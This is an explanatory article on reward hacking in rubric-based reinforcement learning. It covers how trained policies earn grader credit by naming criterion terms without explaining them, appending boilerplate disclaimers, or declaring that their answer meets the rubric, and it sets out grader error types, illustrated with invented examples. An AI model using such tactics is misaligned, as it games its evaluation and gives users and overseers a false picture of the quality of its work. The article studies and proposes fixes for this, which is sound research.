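# Keyword Mention and Criterion-Stuffing in Models Trained on Rubric Rewards

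## How a rubric becomes a reward, and what it means to satisfy a criterion in name only

After a language model's initial training, developers often improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since 2025 a growing number of researchers have used rubrics as the scoring procedure. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A second language model, the grader, reads each answer and marks every criterion met or unmet. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives the weight of each criterion marked met.

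The policy's reward depends on the grader's marks, and a grader will sometimes mark a criterion as met because the answer mentions the right thing, even if the answer doesn't explain or use it. For example, an answer that should explain a drug interaction may get credit just for containing the words "drug interactions". Training can then teach the policy to mention the right terms, whether or not it explains them.

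### Why researchers turned to rubrics

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to rewards of this kind, but points out that they only work for tasks whose outcomes a machine can check. Nobody can write such a test, for example, for advice to a parent whose baby has a fever.

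The usual substitute was a reward model, a network trained on many pairs of answers in which people had picked the better one. Reward models tend to learn superficial features such as length and formatting. A preference between two whole answers also doesn't record what made one better.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI models to write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. One medical prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. A response earns 5 points for applying the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and smaller amounts for showing the calculation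 and using the patient's data. The last criterion, with a weight of −1, concerns failing to mention the risks of overcorrection.

Training on such rubrics improved results on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The best variant scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on a grader's overall 1-to-10 rating.

### One training step

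A training step starts with a prompt. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the policy, a seven-billion-parameter model, writes 16 responses to it, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also uses 16. The grader then receives the prompt, one response and the rubric. In the setup of Mahmoud and colleagues, it checks all the criteria in a single call and returns a short explanation and a true or false for each one.

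A formula turns these verdicts into one number. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, Gunjal and colleagues compute

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader marks that criterion met and 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the available points that the response has collected. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with five criteria and a prompt with twenty.

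Researchers score penalty criteria in different ways. Mahmoud and colleagues add the criterion's weight to the score when a response avoids the fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses another common method, subtracting points when a response commits the fault and counting only the positive weights in the denominator. Gunjal and colleagues also tested what they call implicit aggregation, where the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single score. This did best overall in their tests, but most later work has kept the weighted sum.

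The end of the step turns the 16 rewards into a change in the policy. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list some twenty methods, and the optimizer that appears most often is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO gives response $i$ an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

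where the mean and the standard deviation run over all the responses to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this number depends only on how a response compares with its peers. A reward of 0.4 is good news in a group that averages 0.2 and bad news in a group that averages 0.6. The update makes the text of above-average responses more likely and the text of below-average responses less likely.

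The update applies to the whole response at once. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the grader's long reading of a response against the rubric ends in a single number, which carries no information about which words earned it. If a response contains a sound diagnosis and an empty paragraph on "lifestyle factors", the update reinforces both.

A few methods use the same kind of score differently. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) derives yes/no items from the user's instruction and takes a weighted average of the item scores. It uses this average to pick the better of two responses, then trains on the pair with direct preference optimization, which needs no GRPO group.

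### What the policy sees

Keyword stuffing normally means copying from a list the writer can see, as when a job applicant works phrases from the job advertisement into a CV. In the main studies, the policy can't do this because it doesn't see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues give it only the user's message during training and show the rubric only to the grader. One exception is the method in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), which uses the rubric as scaffolding while the policy generates training responses.

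The policy has to learn what rubrics usually require. If advising the user to see a doctor or listing warning signs earns points on a large share of medical prompts, the policy gains by doing so on nearly all of them, whatever the rubric for a particular prompt contains.

In a side experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the instructions of a policy that had not yet had any rubric training, and had a reference panel of three stronger graders score its answers. The policy scored 0.75 on medical prompts and 0.65 on science prompts. Without the rubric it scored 0.25 and 0.30, and training with a weak grader never raised these scores above 0.38 and 0.36 at any scored checkpoint. The model could evidently do much of what the criteria required once it knew what they were. A policy that can't read the criteria has to guess them, and an easy way to do that is to touch briefly on many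 likely ones. The experiment did not test this last point, which is an inference from the scores.

### Satisfying a criterion in name only

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* gives an example of crude keyword stuffing. The instruction is to describe a company in under 50 words, using "innovation" at least three times. A program that counts the word will pass a response that repeats it and then describes a company whose products break and whose customers leave. The paper presents rubrics as the solution, because a grader using one can also check whether the text is coherent and informative. But a subtler version of the same behavior can get past such a grader.

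Call it mention without fulfillment: a response names what a criterion requires but does not explain, apply or decide it as the criterion requires. The end of that definition matters, because some criteria require very little. In the bicarbonate rubric, one optional item gives 2 points to a response that mentions that the patient's base deficit indicates severe acidosis. Here a mention is all the criterion requires, and a response that supplies it has earned the points. The item on partial correction is different. "Partial correction is an important consideration" contains its key phrase and explains nothing. (Criteria that reward the presence of something are the most exposed to this.)

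The simplest way to satisfy a criterion in name only is to mention a required concept and say nothing more about it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example from its own tests. A patient with a stent asks how often to attend checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says that guidelines differ across regions but asks nothing and gives no schedule, and the grader marks the criterion met. Fan and Yoon call credit for absent content "Vacuous Credit", which also covers answers that never name the missing content. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which tested edited answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward, but naming only the general topic did not.

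A response can also list terms from many criteria together, in one sentence or a run of bullet points, such as "consider infection, dehydration, medication effects and underlying conditions." Each term may match a different criterion, but the response develops none of them. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* reports similar behavior in early experiments, where the trained models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The authors suspected reward hacking, meaning that the model had found a way to raise its score without doing the task, and they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and leave out off-topic material.

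A response can also include a token section, which is a heading with a line or two beneath it, such as "Safety considerations" followed by advice to consult a professional. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a policy can satisfy safety criteria by appending boilerplate disclaimers. Whether such a section is hollow again depends on the criterion's wording, since the section satisfies a criterion that requires a disclaimer but not one that requires the specific risks of a drug.

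Three other faults often appear in the same responses. One is adding correct but unrequested material. Unlike hollow naming, this adds substance, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the two effects on the reward separately. Another is inventing facts, where the response makes a specific claim that is wrong. In an example from Fan and Yoon, a response that states an incorrect sample size has covered the point but not met the criterion. The third is praising one's own answer, such as by calling it complete or accurate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this "self-certification" among the known biases of language-model graders, alongside verbosity and sycophancy.

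Self-praise and mention can be hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues print part of a response to a physics task, the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution under a spacing constraint. The response states that the counting argument comes first, "followed by the partition function Z, and the final Boltzmann distribution is derived", and adds that it meets the rubric criteria. The first statement is a mention without fulfillment, and the second is self-praise. The grader gave this response 1.000, but gave 0.648 to a response from another training run that wrote out the partition function and the constraint. The policy was never given a rubric, though it was first trained on answers that a teacher model wrote with access to the rubric.

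### An invented example

In this invented example, a bakery owner needs a delivery van for five years and can either lease one for $400 a month or buy one for $20,000 and sell it afterwards for about $6,000. The question is which option is better. The rubric has five criteria worth 20 points.

The hollow answer reads: "Choosing between leasing and buying is a big decision for any business. You should compare the total five-year cost of each option, taking resale value and repairs into account. When to reconsider: the best choice may change as your circumstances change." It mentions the five-year cost without calculating it, lists resale value and repairs, which are terms from two more criteria, and ends with a section on when to reconsider that doesn't say which changes would matter.

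The real answer, which leaves out repairs, reads: "Buy the van. Leasing comes to $24,000 over five years. Buying comes to $14,000 once you subtract the $6,000 you get back at the end; without the resale the two would be only $4,000 apart. If you may give up deliveries within a year, take a short lease instead."

| Criterion | Weight | Hollow answer, lenient grader | Hollow answer, strict grader | Real answer, either grader |
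|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the five-year cost of each option | 5 | met | unmet | met |
| Recommends leasing or buying | 5 | unmet | unmet | met |
| Shows how resale value changes the comparison | 4 | met | unmet | met |
| States a condition that would favor the other option | 3 | met | unmet | met |
| Explains who pays for repairs under each option | 3 | met | unmet | unmet |
| **Reward** | 20 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 0/20 = 0.00 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

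The lenient grader can still do harm even though the real answer wins under both graders, because GRPO compares each response with the group average, and the hollow answer only has to beat that average to be reinforced. Suppose the policy wrote two more responses to the same prompt. One does the arithmetic correctly, including resale, but never makes a recommendation (9 points, 0.45). The other is just "Buy it" (5 points, 0.25). Both graders give these two responses the same scores.

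With the strict grader, the group averages 0.39 and the hollow answer has an advantage of −1.25. With the lenient grader, the average rises to 0.575 and the hollow answer's advantage is +0.73, so training makes such answers more likely. The lenient grader made four wrong awards here, but Fan and Yoon report that correcting even one can reverse the sign of a response's advantage.

The error also affects responses that the lenient grader scored correctly. The response with the right arithmetic and no recommendation gets the same score from both graders, but its advantage is +0.20 under the strict grader and −0.52 under the lenient one. The lenient grader's score for the hollow answer raises the average, so the update pushes the policy away from doing the arithmetic.

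## Which criteria a mention can satisfy

The strict grader in the bakery example gave the hollow answer no credit because every criterion required some work, such as a calculation or a recommendation. If the first criterion had been "Mentions the five-year cost of each option", the grader would have had to mark it as met. Even a careful grader can only enforce what a criterion requires, so the criterion's wording determines whether a bare mention is enough to meet it.

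### Small differences in wording

Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to make each item one sentence that spells out what to look for. Their sample items open with words such as "Identifies", "Explains that" and "States". One of them requires the response to explain that a certain type of CT scan detects urinary stones of varying sizes and compositions. A single clause satisfies this item, since "explains that" means little more here than "states that". The policy still has to supply the fact, but it doesn't have to give a reason, as it would if the item began "Explains why".

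A mention can also avoid a penalty. One sample penalty begins "Does not mention", so a response avoids losing points by mentioning the item. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats what it calls pitfalls similarly. The grader answers PRESENT if the response makes the mistake or leaves out something the pitfall requires. A negative weight therefore doesn't make a criterion absence-based, because some penalties are for leaving something out.

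Criteria that list examples are also easier to satisfy. Mahmoud and colleagues instruct their graders to mark a criterion met only if the response satisfies every part of it, except when the criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including". In their illustration, a criterion about practical ways to save electricity at home lists lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices, and a response that mentions only LED bulbs meets it. The grader makes no error here, because the rubric's author wrote the list as suggestions.

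*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* includes a HealthBench prompt from a user who feels sick every few hours and vomits after trying to eat. One criterion in the rubric gives 5 points to a response that seeks more context, either by asking questions or by suggesting what further information would help. The trained model wrote that it is important to consider when the symptoms began, any accompanying symptoms such as fever, and recent activities. The paper credits this sentence with meeting that criterion and another worth 7 points. The sentence doesn't ask the user anything, but the credit is defensible because the criterion also accepts suggestions about what information would help. If the criterion had accepted only questions, the sentence would have been a mention without fulfillment, like the answer to the stent patient that never asked where the patient lived.

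### How much of the weight rewards presence

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the grader must check. The criteria came from the rubrics for 500 prompts in *RubricHub* (2026), a published rubric dataset. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Absence-based criteria carried 8.6 percent, and the rest was uncategorized.

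The table lists the categories with an example of each, and shows how often a medical policy's responses satisfied them before and after training with the stronger of the paper's two training graders. The rates are weighted by each criterion's points and averaged over several judges. The last column shows how the same policy changed on HealthBench, whose rubrics it did not train on.

| Category | Example | Share of weight | Satisfied before and after training | Change in points | Change on HealthBench |
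|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | "discusses treatment options for X" | 3.3% | 35.0% → 58.4% | +23.4 | +8.6 |
| Entity enumeration | "Lists at least three symptoms of X" | 17.9% | 28.0% → 46.1% | +18.1 | +10.7 |
| Specific assertion | "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy" | 49.4% | 21.1% → 33.7% | +12.5 | +8.6 |
| Safety disclaimer | "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider" | 8.4% | 25.6% → 60.4% | +34.9 | +10.8 |
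| Style and communication | "uses clear, jargon-free language" | 11.3% | 54.2% → 59.9% | +5.7 | +1.2 |
| Verified correctness | "contains no medically incorrect statements" | 3.6% | 36.2% → 39.1% | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Constraint | "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" | 5.0% | 59.4% → 53.0% | −6.3 | −4.5 |

The first five categories are presence-based and the last two are absence-based. HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1 percent of its weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5 percent on absence-based ones. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this partly to its penalty criteria, one of which deducts points for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal.

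They also suggest that the imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts and warnings an answer should contain, but not all the ways it might be misleading, padded or subtly false.

A bare mention can satisfy much less than 90.2 percent of a rubric. "Blood composition changes during pregnancy" mentions the subject of the plasma criterion but fails it, because that criterion requires a particular claim. Such specific assertions make up about half of the weight. Short, generic text is much more likely to satisfy criteria that call for topic mentions, lists or disclaimers, which together make up just under 30 percent. But in many of these cases, such as advice to see a doctor, the short text is all that the criterion requires, so the response has earned the points.

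The classifier also puts some criteria in the wrong category. One HealthBench criterion requires the response to explain that venous dermatitis, a skin condition, shares features with other conditions. The classifier labeled it as entity enumeration, though it doesn't require a list. Mistakes like this make the individual categories less reliable, but they don't affect the split between presence and absence, because the assigned category and the correct one are on the same side of it.

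### What the rising rates leave open

The changes during training are consistent with a policy that learns to get the easiest points first. Disclaimers gained the most, followed by topic mentions, lists and specific assertions. The order is the same after adjusting for how much room each category had to improve. Training closed 47 percent of the gap to full satisfaction for disclaimers, 36 percent for topic mentions, 25 percent for lists and 16 percent for specific assertions.

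On HealthBench, though, the order mostly disappears. The same four categories gained between 8.6 and 10.8 points, with almost equal gains for disclaimers and lists. The difference between presence and absence does carry over. Presence-based satisfaction rose by 14.9 points on the first set of rubrics and 8.7 on HealthBench, while absence-based satisfaction fell by 2.0 and 0.3.

The categories that are easiest to satisfy also contributed less to the overall increase of 13.5 points than their steep gains suggest. Multiplying each category's gain by its share of the weight attributes about 6.2 points to specific assertions, 3.2 to lists and 2.9 to disclaimers. Topic mentions, the category that a bare mention satisfies most easily, contributed about 0.8.

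A policy that learns to include more correct and relevant facts will also satisfy more presence-based criteria, so rising satisfaction alone doesn't show that the answers became hollow. The answers in this run grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800, and when the answer to a given prompt got longer, its presence-based satisfaction tended to rise (a correlation of 0.53, against roughly zero for absence-based satisfaction). The extra text could contain real explanations, bare names or both. Mahmoud and colleagues call their analysis correlational. Judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers, but that preference doesn't show which criteria the policy satisfied by mention alone.

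### Adding a name to a finished answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the question more directly by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 training prompts in each of four domains and grading them again. One edit appended text that names a concrete checklist item without analyzing it. A second added correct material that nobody had requested. Because no training takes place, any change in the reward comes from the edit or from noise in the grading.

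The reward here is the usual weighted sum, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Domain | Reward change from naming an item | Reward change from adding unrequested substance | Naming edits that left the reward unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 37 of 300 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 66 of 300 |
| Writing | +1.3 (not significant) | +18.9 | 71 of 300 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | 195 of 300 |

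Naming clearly raises the reward in medicine, by 7.3 points (95 percent interval 5.9 to 8.7), which is the value of about two criteria in a rubric of 30 equally weighted ones. Some of that gain may be noise, because paraphrasing alone raised the reward of a medical answer by 1.1 points. The gain in dialogue is smaller, at 2.4 points, and the paper reports no detectable gain in writing or science.

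In medicine, an edit that named only the general topic changed the reward by −0.4 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +0.8. The prompts, rubrics and grader were the same as in the other medical test, so the difference between the two results must come from what the edits named. The grader rewarded mentions of specific items but not of the subject area. This fits the classification by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which topic mentions carry only 3.3 percent of the weight, leaving little for such an edit to gain.

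Naming an item also paid more than three times as much as another medical edit, which satisfied a criterion in part and gained 2.2 points. It paid far less than real content, however. The medical reward for naming was 32 percent of the reward for unrequested substance, and in dialogue the figure was 13 percent. A policy that can write substance has more to gain by doing that, and bare names are mainly a supplement for what it can't or doesn't develop. (The medical payment also depends on how the verdicts are combined, and it disappears when criteria only count in groups.)

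The test has two limits. The paper describes the naming edits but doesn't print any, so readers can't judge how empty the added text was. The 7.3 points also combine credit for criteria that a mention does satisfy with credit that the grader gave too leniently. The undeserved part could be anywhere from small to nearly all of the total.

### A medical rubric and a science criterion

The criteria suggest why the domains differ. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* prints part of the rubric for a patient who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and wants to know the cause. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in all. One gives 7 points to a response that "describes whiplash or neck muscle strain as common post-collision injuries". The sentence "Whiplash is common after a collision" would earn them. Another gives 8 points for stating explicitly that the pain began after a car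 accident, which a response can do by repeating what the patient said.

In the paper's science example, the response must derive a threshold energy from the four-momentum invariant. The threshold energy is the minimum energy at which a particle reaction can happen, and the invariant is a combination of energy and momentum that has the same value for every observer. Someone who writes only "the threshold energy follows from the four-momentum invariant" has named both without deriving one from the other, and a grader can easily see that the equations are missing.

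From examples like these, the authors conclude that a name often satisfies medical criteria but not science criteria. The examples support this, but the comparison between domains can't establish it, because the rubrics also differ in structure. Science prompts have 7.5 criteria on average, in graded tiers and with some negative weights. Prompts in the other three domains average between 27 and 32 criteria, all with positive weights. The science rubrics come from Gunjal and colleagues and the others from RubricHub, so different people and models produced them. The authors acknowledge that four domains aren't enough to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric's structure.

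The number of criteria matters most for the last column of the table. The paper cites the 195 unchanged science rewards as evidence that naming can't satisfy science criteria, but a short rubric would produce many unchanged rewards in any case. Suppose a naming edit had a 6 percent chance of changing the verdict on any single criterion, whatever the domain. About 47 of 300 edits would leave every verdict unchanged with 30 criteria, and about 189 would with 7.5 criteria, which is close to the 37 in medicine and the 195 in science. The calculation is crude because it treats verdicts as independent, but it shows that the number of unchanged rewards is weak evidence about the wording of the criteria.

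The average change in reward is better evidence. A typical science criterion carries about 13 percent of the available points, so if naming edits had satisfied a criterion even one time in five, the average would have risen by more than two points. It fell slightly. Rubric length also can't explain why naming added 7.3 points in medicine and 1.3 in writing, because both domains have long rubrics of positive criteria from the same dataset. Something about the medical criteria or the medical task makes names more valuable there. Grading the same answers against two versions of each criterion, one that requires a mention and one that requires an explanation, would test the effect of wording directly.

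### Rewriting a criterion so that a mention fails

Researchers have often presented rubrics as the solution to keyword tricks. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* makes this argument with the example about "innovation" and with a restaurant review that must be one sentence long and use the word "delicious" at least five times. Both examples are invented illustrations, and neither shows behavior observed in training.

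The model answer for the review is a coherent description of delicious soup, noodles and dumplings, but it is two sentences long instead of one. A program that counts sentences would have rejected it, while a reader looking for good prose can easily miss the extra sentence. This is one reason to use both methods, as *RubricHub* does by leaving objective requirements such as format and word count to rule-based checks.

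A rubric also gives less protection when its criteria resemble keyword rules. The whiplash criterion works much like a search for "whiplash" that also accepts synonyms. A separate criterion for coherence won't catch a response that mentions whiplash in a coherent sentence without discussing it further.

The remedy is to write down what the mention has to accomplish. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does this in its instructions to a language model that rewrites medical checklists. The instructions rule out lists of things to mention and require each new criterion to describe what a good answer achieves for the particular question and what would make it fail. A grader should have to read the whole answer rather than decide by "scanning for a keyword or a single sentence". HealthBench already has some criteria of this kind. One for the nausea prompt requires a direct answer to the user's question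 and explicitly excludes merely suggesting a professional consultation.

Applied to the whiplash criterion, this could give:

> The response tells the patient which neck symptoms would suggest something more serious than whiplash or a muscle strain. A response that only lists whiplash or strain as a possible cause does not meet this criterion.

"Whiplash is common after a collision" satisfied the old criterion but fails the new one. A response would pass if it said, "A strained neck is usually stiff and sore. Numbness or weakness in your arms can mean a spinal injury, so call an ambulance if you notice either." Both criteria are about the same injury, but the new one requires information the patient can act on.

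Rewriting a rubric takes more knowledge of the subject than listing facts does, because somebody has to decide what each fact is for. It is also easy to slip back into the old style. One part of the paper's rewritten rubric for the car accident fails a response that omits CT imaging of both painful regions, and a response might get past that condition by naming the scan. The new whiplash criterion has a similar weakness, since a policy could learn to add "numbness or weakness" to every answer about neck pain, including those where other warning signs matter more. That would still be more useful to the patient than the bare word "whiplash", and harder to learn, because the right warning signs differ from one injury to the next.

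There is little direct evidence on how much rewriting helps, but *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* shows that bad wording can hurt. A policy trained with ordinary rubric rewards scored 52.0 on HealthBench when it used the original medical rubrics, and 43.7 when vague or subjective criteria were added to them. The paper didn't measure whether the answers became hollow.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the opposite change in science, rewriting each criterion in the new style while keeping its weight and the weighted sum. In two training runs, a score for how focused and suitable the answers were was 2.1 and 1.6 points higher than with the original criteria, but both intervals included zero. Naming an item already earned no reward in science, so the rewording had no such reward to remove. The paper doesn't report the same one-to-one rewording for medicine, where naming earned the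 most.

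## Why graders accept a mention as fulfillment

Careful wording helps only if the grader applies it. In the bakery example, "Works out the five-year cost of each option" clearly requires a calculation, but the lenient grader credited an answer that only told the owner to compare the costs. Real graders make similar mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from four training runs, where the training grader marked a criterion met and all three members of the reference panel marked it unmet.

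### Many verdicts in one call

The grader in these runs checks the whole rubric in a single call. The rubrics that were sorted into categories have about 26 criteria each, so the grader has to find the relevant passage, write an explanation and reach a verdict about 26 times.

The grader writes an explanation for each criterion before giving its verdict. Because a language model generates text in order, the verdict can draw on the explanation. This should help by making the grader point to something in the response before it decides, but a bare mention is enough to point to. Suppose a criterion requires the response to explain why doctors correct only part of a deficit, and the response just calls partial correction "an important consideration". The grader can truthfully write that the response addresses partial correction, and can then easily conclude that the criterion is met. Nobody has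 tested this account directly. One grading template in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) puts the verdict first, followed by a short reason that has to agree with it, so the written reason can't inform the verdict.

The grader can only mark a criterion as met or not met, so it has to round up or down when a response does half of what the criterion requires. Mahmoud and colleagues tell it to round down, but a large part of the incorrect credits are cases where it rounded up.

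Evidence is mixed on whether grading each criterion in a separate call improves accuracy. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives its most trusted grader one criterion at a time, but when Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical criteria that way, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with human labels on 2,458 criteria for research reports and for transcripts of coding agents at work. Putting several criteria into one call made little consistent difference for the reports. For the transcripts, every grader tested lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. The transcripts average 49,400 tokens (words or parts of words) and the reports 7,100. Medical answers of a few thousand characters are shorter than either,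 so separate calls would probably leave most of the incorrect credits in place.

### Six ways to give too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sort the incorrect credits into six types. Their published examples deliberately leave out the subject matter, so the ones below are invented. In every row, a patient who has just started warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to watch for, and the grader wrongly marks the criterion met.

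| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the response offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | Tells the patient to have regular blood tests and to keep their diet steady | "You will need regular blood tests." |
| Topical alignment | 21.1% | States that suddenly eating more leafy greens can weaken the drug's effect | "Diet is an important consideration with warfarin." |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | Tells the patient to ask a pharmacist before taking any new medicine | "Be careful with warfarin, as with any prescription drug." |
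| Missing supporting element | 16.6% | Advises against ibuprofen and explains that it raises the risk of bleeding | "Avoid ibuprofen." |
| Concept substitution | 8.3% | Recommends regular tests of how long the blood takes to clot | "Have your platelet count checked regularly." |
| Incomplete enumeration | 3.1% | Lists at least three signs of bleeding | "Watch for black stools and unusual bruising." |

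The sentence about diet is the plainest case of mention without fulfillment because it names the subject but makes no claim about it. "Avoid ibuprofen" is also a case, since the advice is sound but the response omits the reason the criterion requires. Topical alignment and missing supporting elements together make up just under 38 percent of the incorrect credits.

In some cases of inferred content, the grader accepts a related statement as the required content. The answer to the stent patient said that guidelines differ across regions, and the grader treated this as asking where the patient lived. In other cases, such as the pharmacist row, the response doesn't name the required content at all, and the grader infers it because it seems generally plausible.

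A response with a missing conjunct usually addresses one part of the criterion in substance. It is a case of mention without fulfillment only if it also names the other part without addressing it. Concept substitution, where the response provides the wrong thing, and incomplete enumeration, where it provides too little of the right thing, are mostly different faults.

The types overlap, though. One published description of incomplete enumeration concerns a grader that accepted several examples when the criterion required at least three to be "explicitly explained". Naming items without explaining them is the behavior at issue, but here it is counted in the smallest category. Some topical-alignment cases may also involve a detailed claim that is wrong or imprecise. The 38 percent is therefore a rough estimate of how many of these errors are mentions without substance, and the true share could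 be much higher or lower.

### Labels made from explanations

Language models also did the labeling. For each incorrect credit, GPT-5.4 received the criterion, the training grader's explanation for marking it met, and the three panel members' explanations for marking it unmet. It then wrote one sentence beginning "The verifier failed because it", and was told to describe the logic of the failure without mentioning any medical or scientific content. Clustering these sentences produced the six types, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned each sentence to a type.

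The paper does not list the response among GPT-5.4's inputs, so GPT-5.4 had to infer what the response contained from the four graders' explanations. This makes it hard to tell an empty mention from a poor attempt. The fixed opening also assumes that the training grader was wrong. GPT-5.4 was on the reference panel, so its own judgments were part of the disagreements it was explaining. The paper reports no human check of the labels.

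Each case gets a single label, even when a response lacks both a required part and a required reason. Every checkpoint in a run answered the same 300 prompts, so one awkward criterion can be counted many times.

The mix of errors barely changed over training or between medicine and science. It was also nearly the same for both training graders, although the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues take this similarity as a sign of fundamental limits in checking rubrics with language models. A simpler explanation is that both graders used the same rubrics and the same two models labeled their errors. If a rubric has many two-part criteria, any grader that makes mistakes will sometimes give credit when only one part is met.

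Peng and colleagues provide better support for the general pattern. They read the errors of strong graders by hand, compared them with the reasons people gave, and found two main kinds of error. In "partial satisfaction", a grader accepts fragmentary evidence as full fulfillment. In "requirement expansion", it demands something the criterion never required, such as particular wording. Partial satisfaction appeared even though Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that combine several independent conditions, where missing conditions would be most common.

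They also found that strong graders seldom err on the same items. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the sets of errors overlapped by 16.1 percent on average for research reports and 20.6 percent for coding. This is compatible with the stable mix that Mahmoud and colleagues report, since two graders can make the same kinds of mistake about different criteria. The low overlap suggests that a second grader from another family would catch many hollow mentions that the first accepts. Asking the same grader repeatedly helps less. Peng and colleagues got most of the benefit from three to five votes, and further votes could not correct the mistakes a grader makes every time.

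### Why naming a topic can earn nothing

The 21.1 percent for topical alignment seems hard to reconcile with the editing test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where naming only the general topic lowered the medical reward by 0.4 points. If graders so readily accept topical relevance as fulfillment, that edit should have raised the reward.

The two figures measure different things. The 21.1 percent is a share of graders' errors, so it doesn't show how often a topical sentence fails to earn credit. A policy might write a dozen such sentences and receive credit for only one, and that one would still be included in the count. The editing test averages over successful and unsuccessful edits, and its interval reaches up to +0.8 points. In a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, one criterion is worth about 3.3 points, so the test can't rule out that roughly one edit in four earned credit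 for an extra criterion.

An answer to a medical question usually names its topic already. If a lenient grader gives credit for discussing diet, the unedited answer may already have received that credit, in which case adding another remark about diet doesn't raise the score. The error count includes all credit of this kind, while the editing test measures only the change in score caused by the added text.

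Mahmoud and colleagues use the label whenever the grader checked for relevance but failed to verify the exact claim, so it also covers responses that say something specific but inaccurate. The graders differ too, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* takes its rewards from the model Doubao-mini. Repeating the topic edits with GPT-4o-mini, on answers that don't already mention the topic, would show how much of the gap remains.

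### What the instructions prevent and permit

Mahmoud and colleagues' grading template requires a response to meet every part of a criterion, yet the grader's most common error is to accept responses that meet only some parts. The template's examples may not help much. In one, a response to a question about saving electricity recommends leaving the lights on overnight, which the grader should mark as not meeting the criterion. In another, the response recommends LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices, which meets it. Neither resembles a response that calls saving electricity important but suggests no way to do it.

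The exception for criteria containing "such as" or "including" protects a good answer whose examples differ from the rubric's, but it also lets a response pass with a single item. The 53,447 incorrect credits don't include credit given this way, because the reference panel uses the same template and makes the same allowance.

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a method that rewrites training prompts together with their rubrics, instructs the grader to score concepts rather than exact terms. In the paper's example, a response can meet a criterion about the surface-area-to-volume ratio by stating that smaller objects have proportionally more surface. This rule protects responses that explain an idea in plain words. In principle it also works against keyword stuffing, since the right term no longer guarantees credit. But the grader can still give credit for a different concept that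 it mistakes for the required one, as happens in both concept substitution and topical alignment.

Zhang and colleagues try to limit this problem with a further rule that a concept must be "explicitly stated or directly implied", and the grader may not fill gaps. But graders disagree widely about where direct implication ends and gap-filling begins. On 100 verdicts that people also judged, DeepSeek-V3.1 marked 25 criteria met that the people considered unmet, and none unmet that they considered met. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly marked one criterion met and 18 unmet. The annotators could see the models' labels and reasoning, which may have swayed them, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two models.

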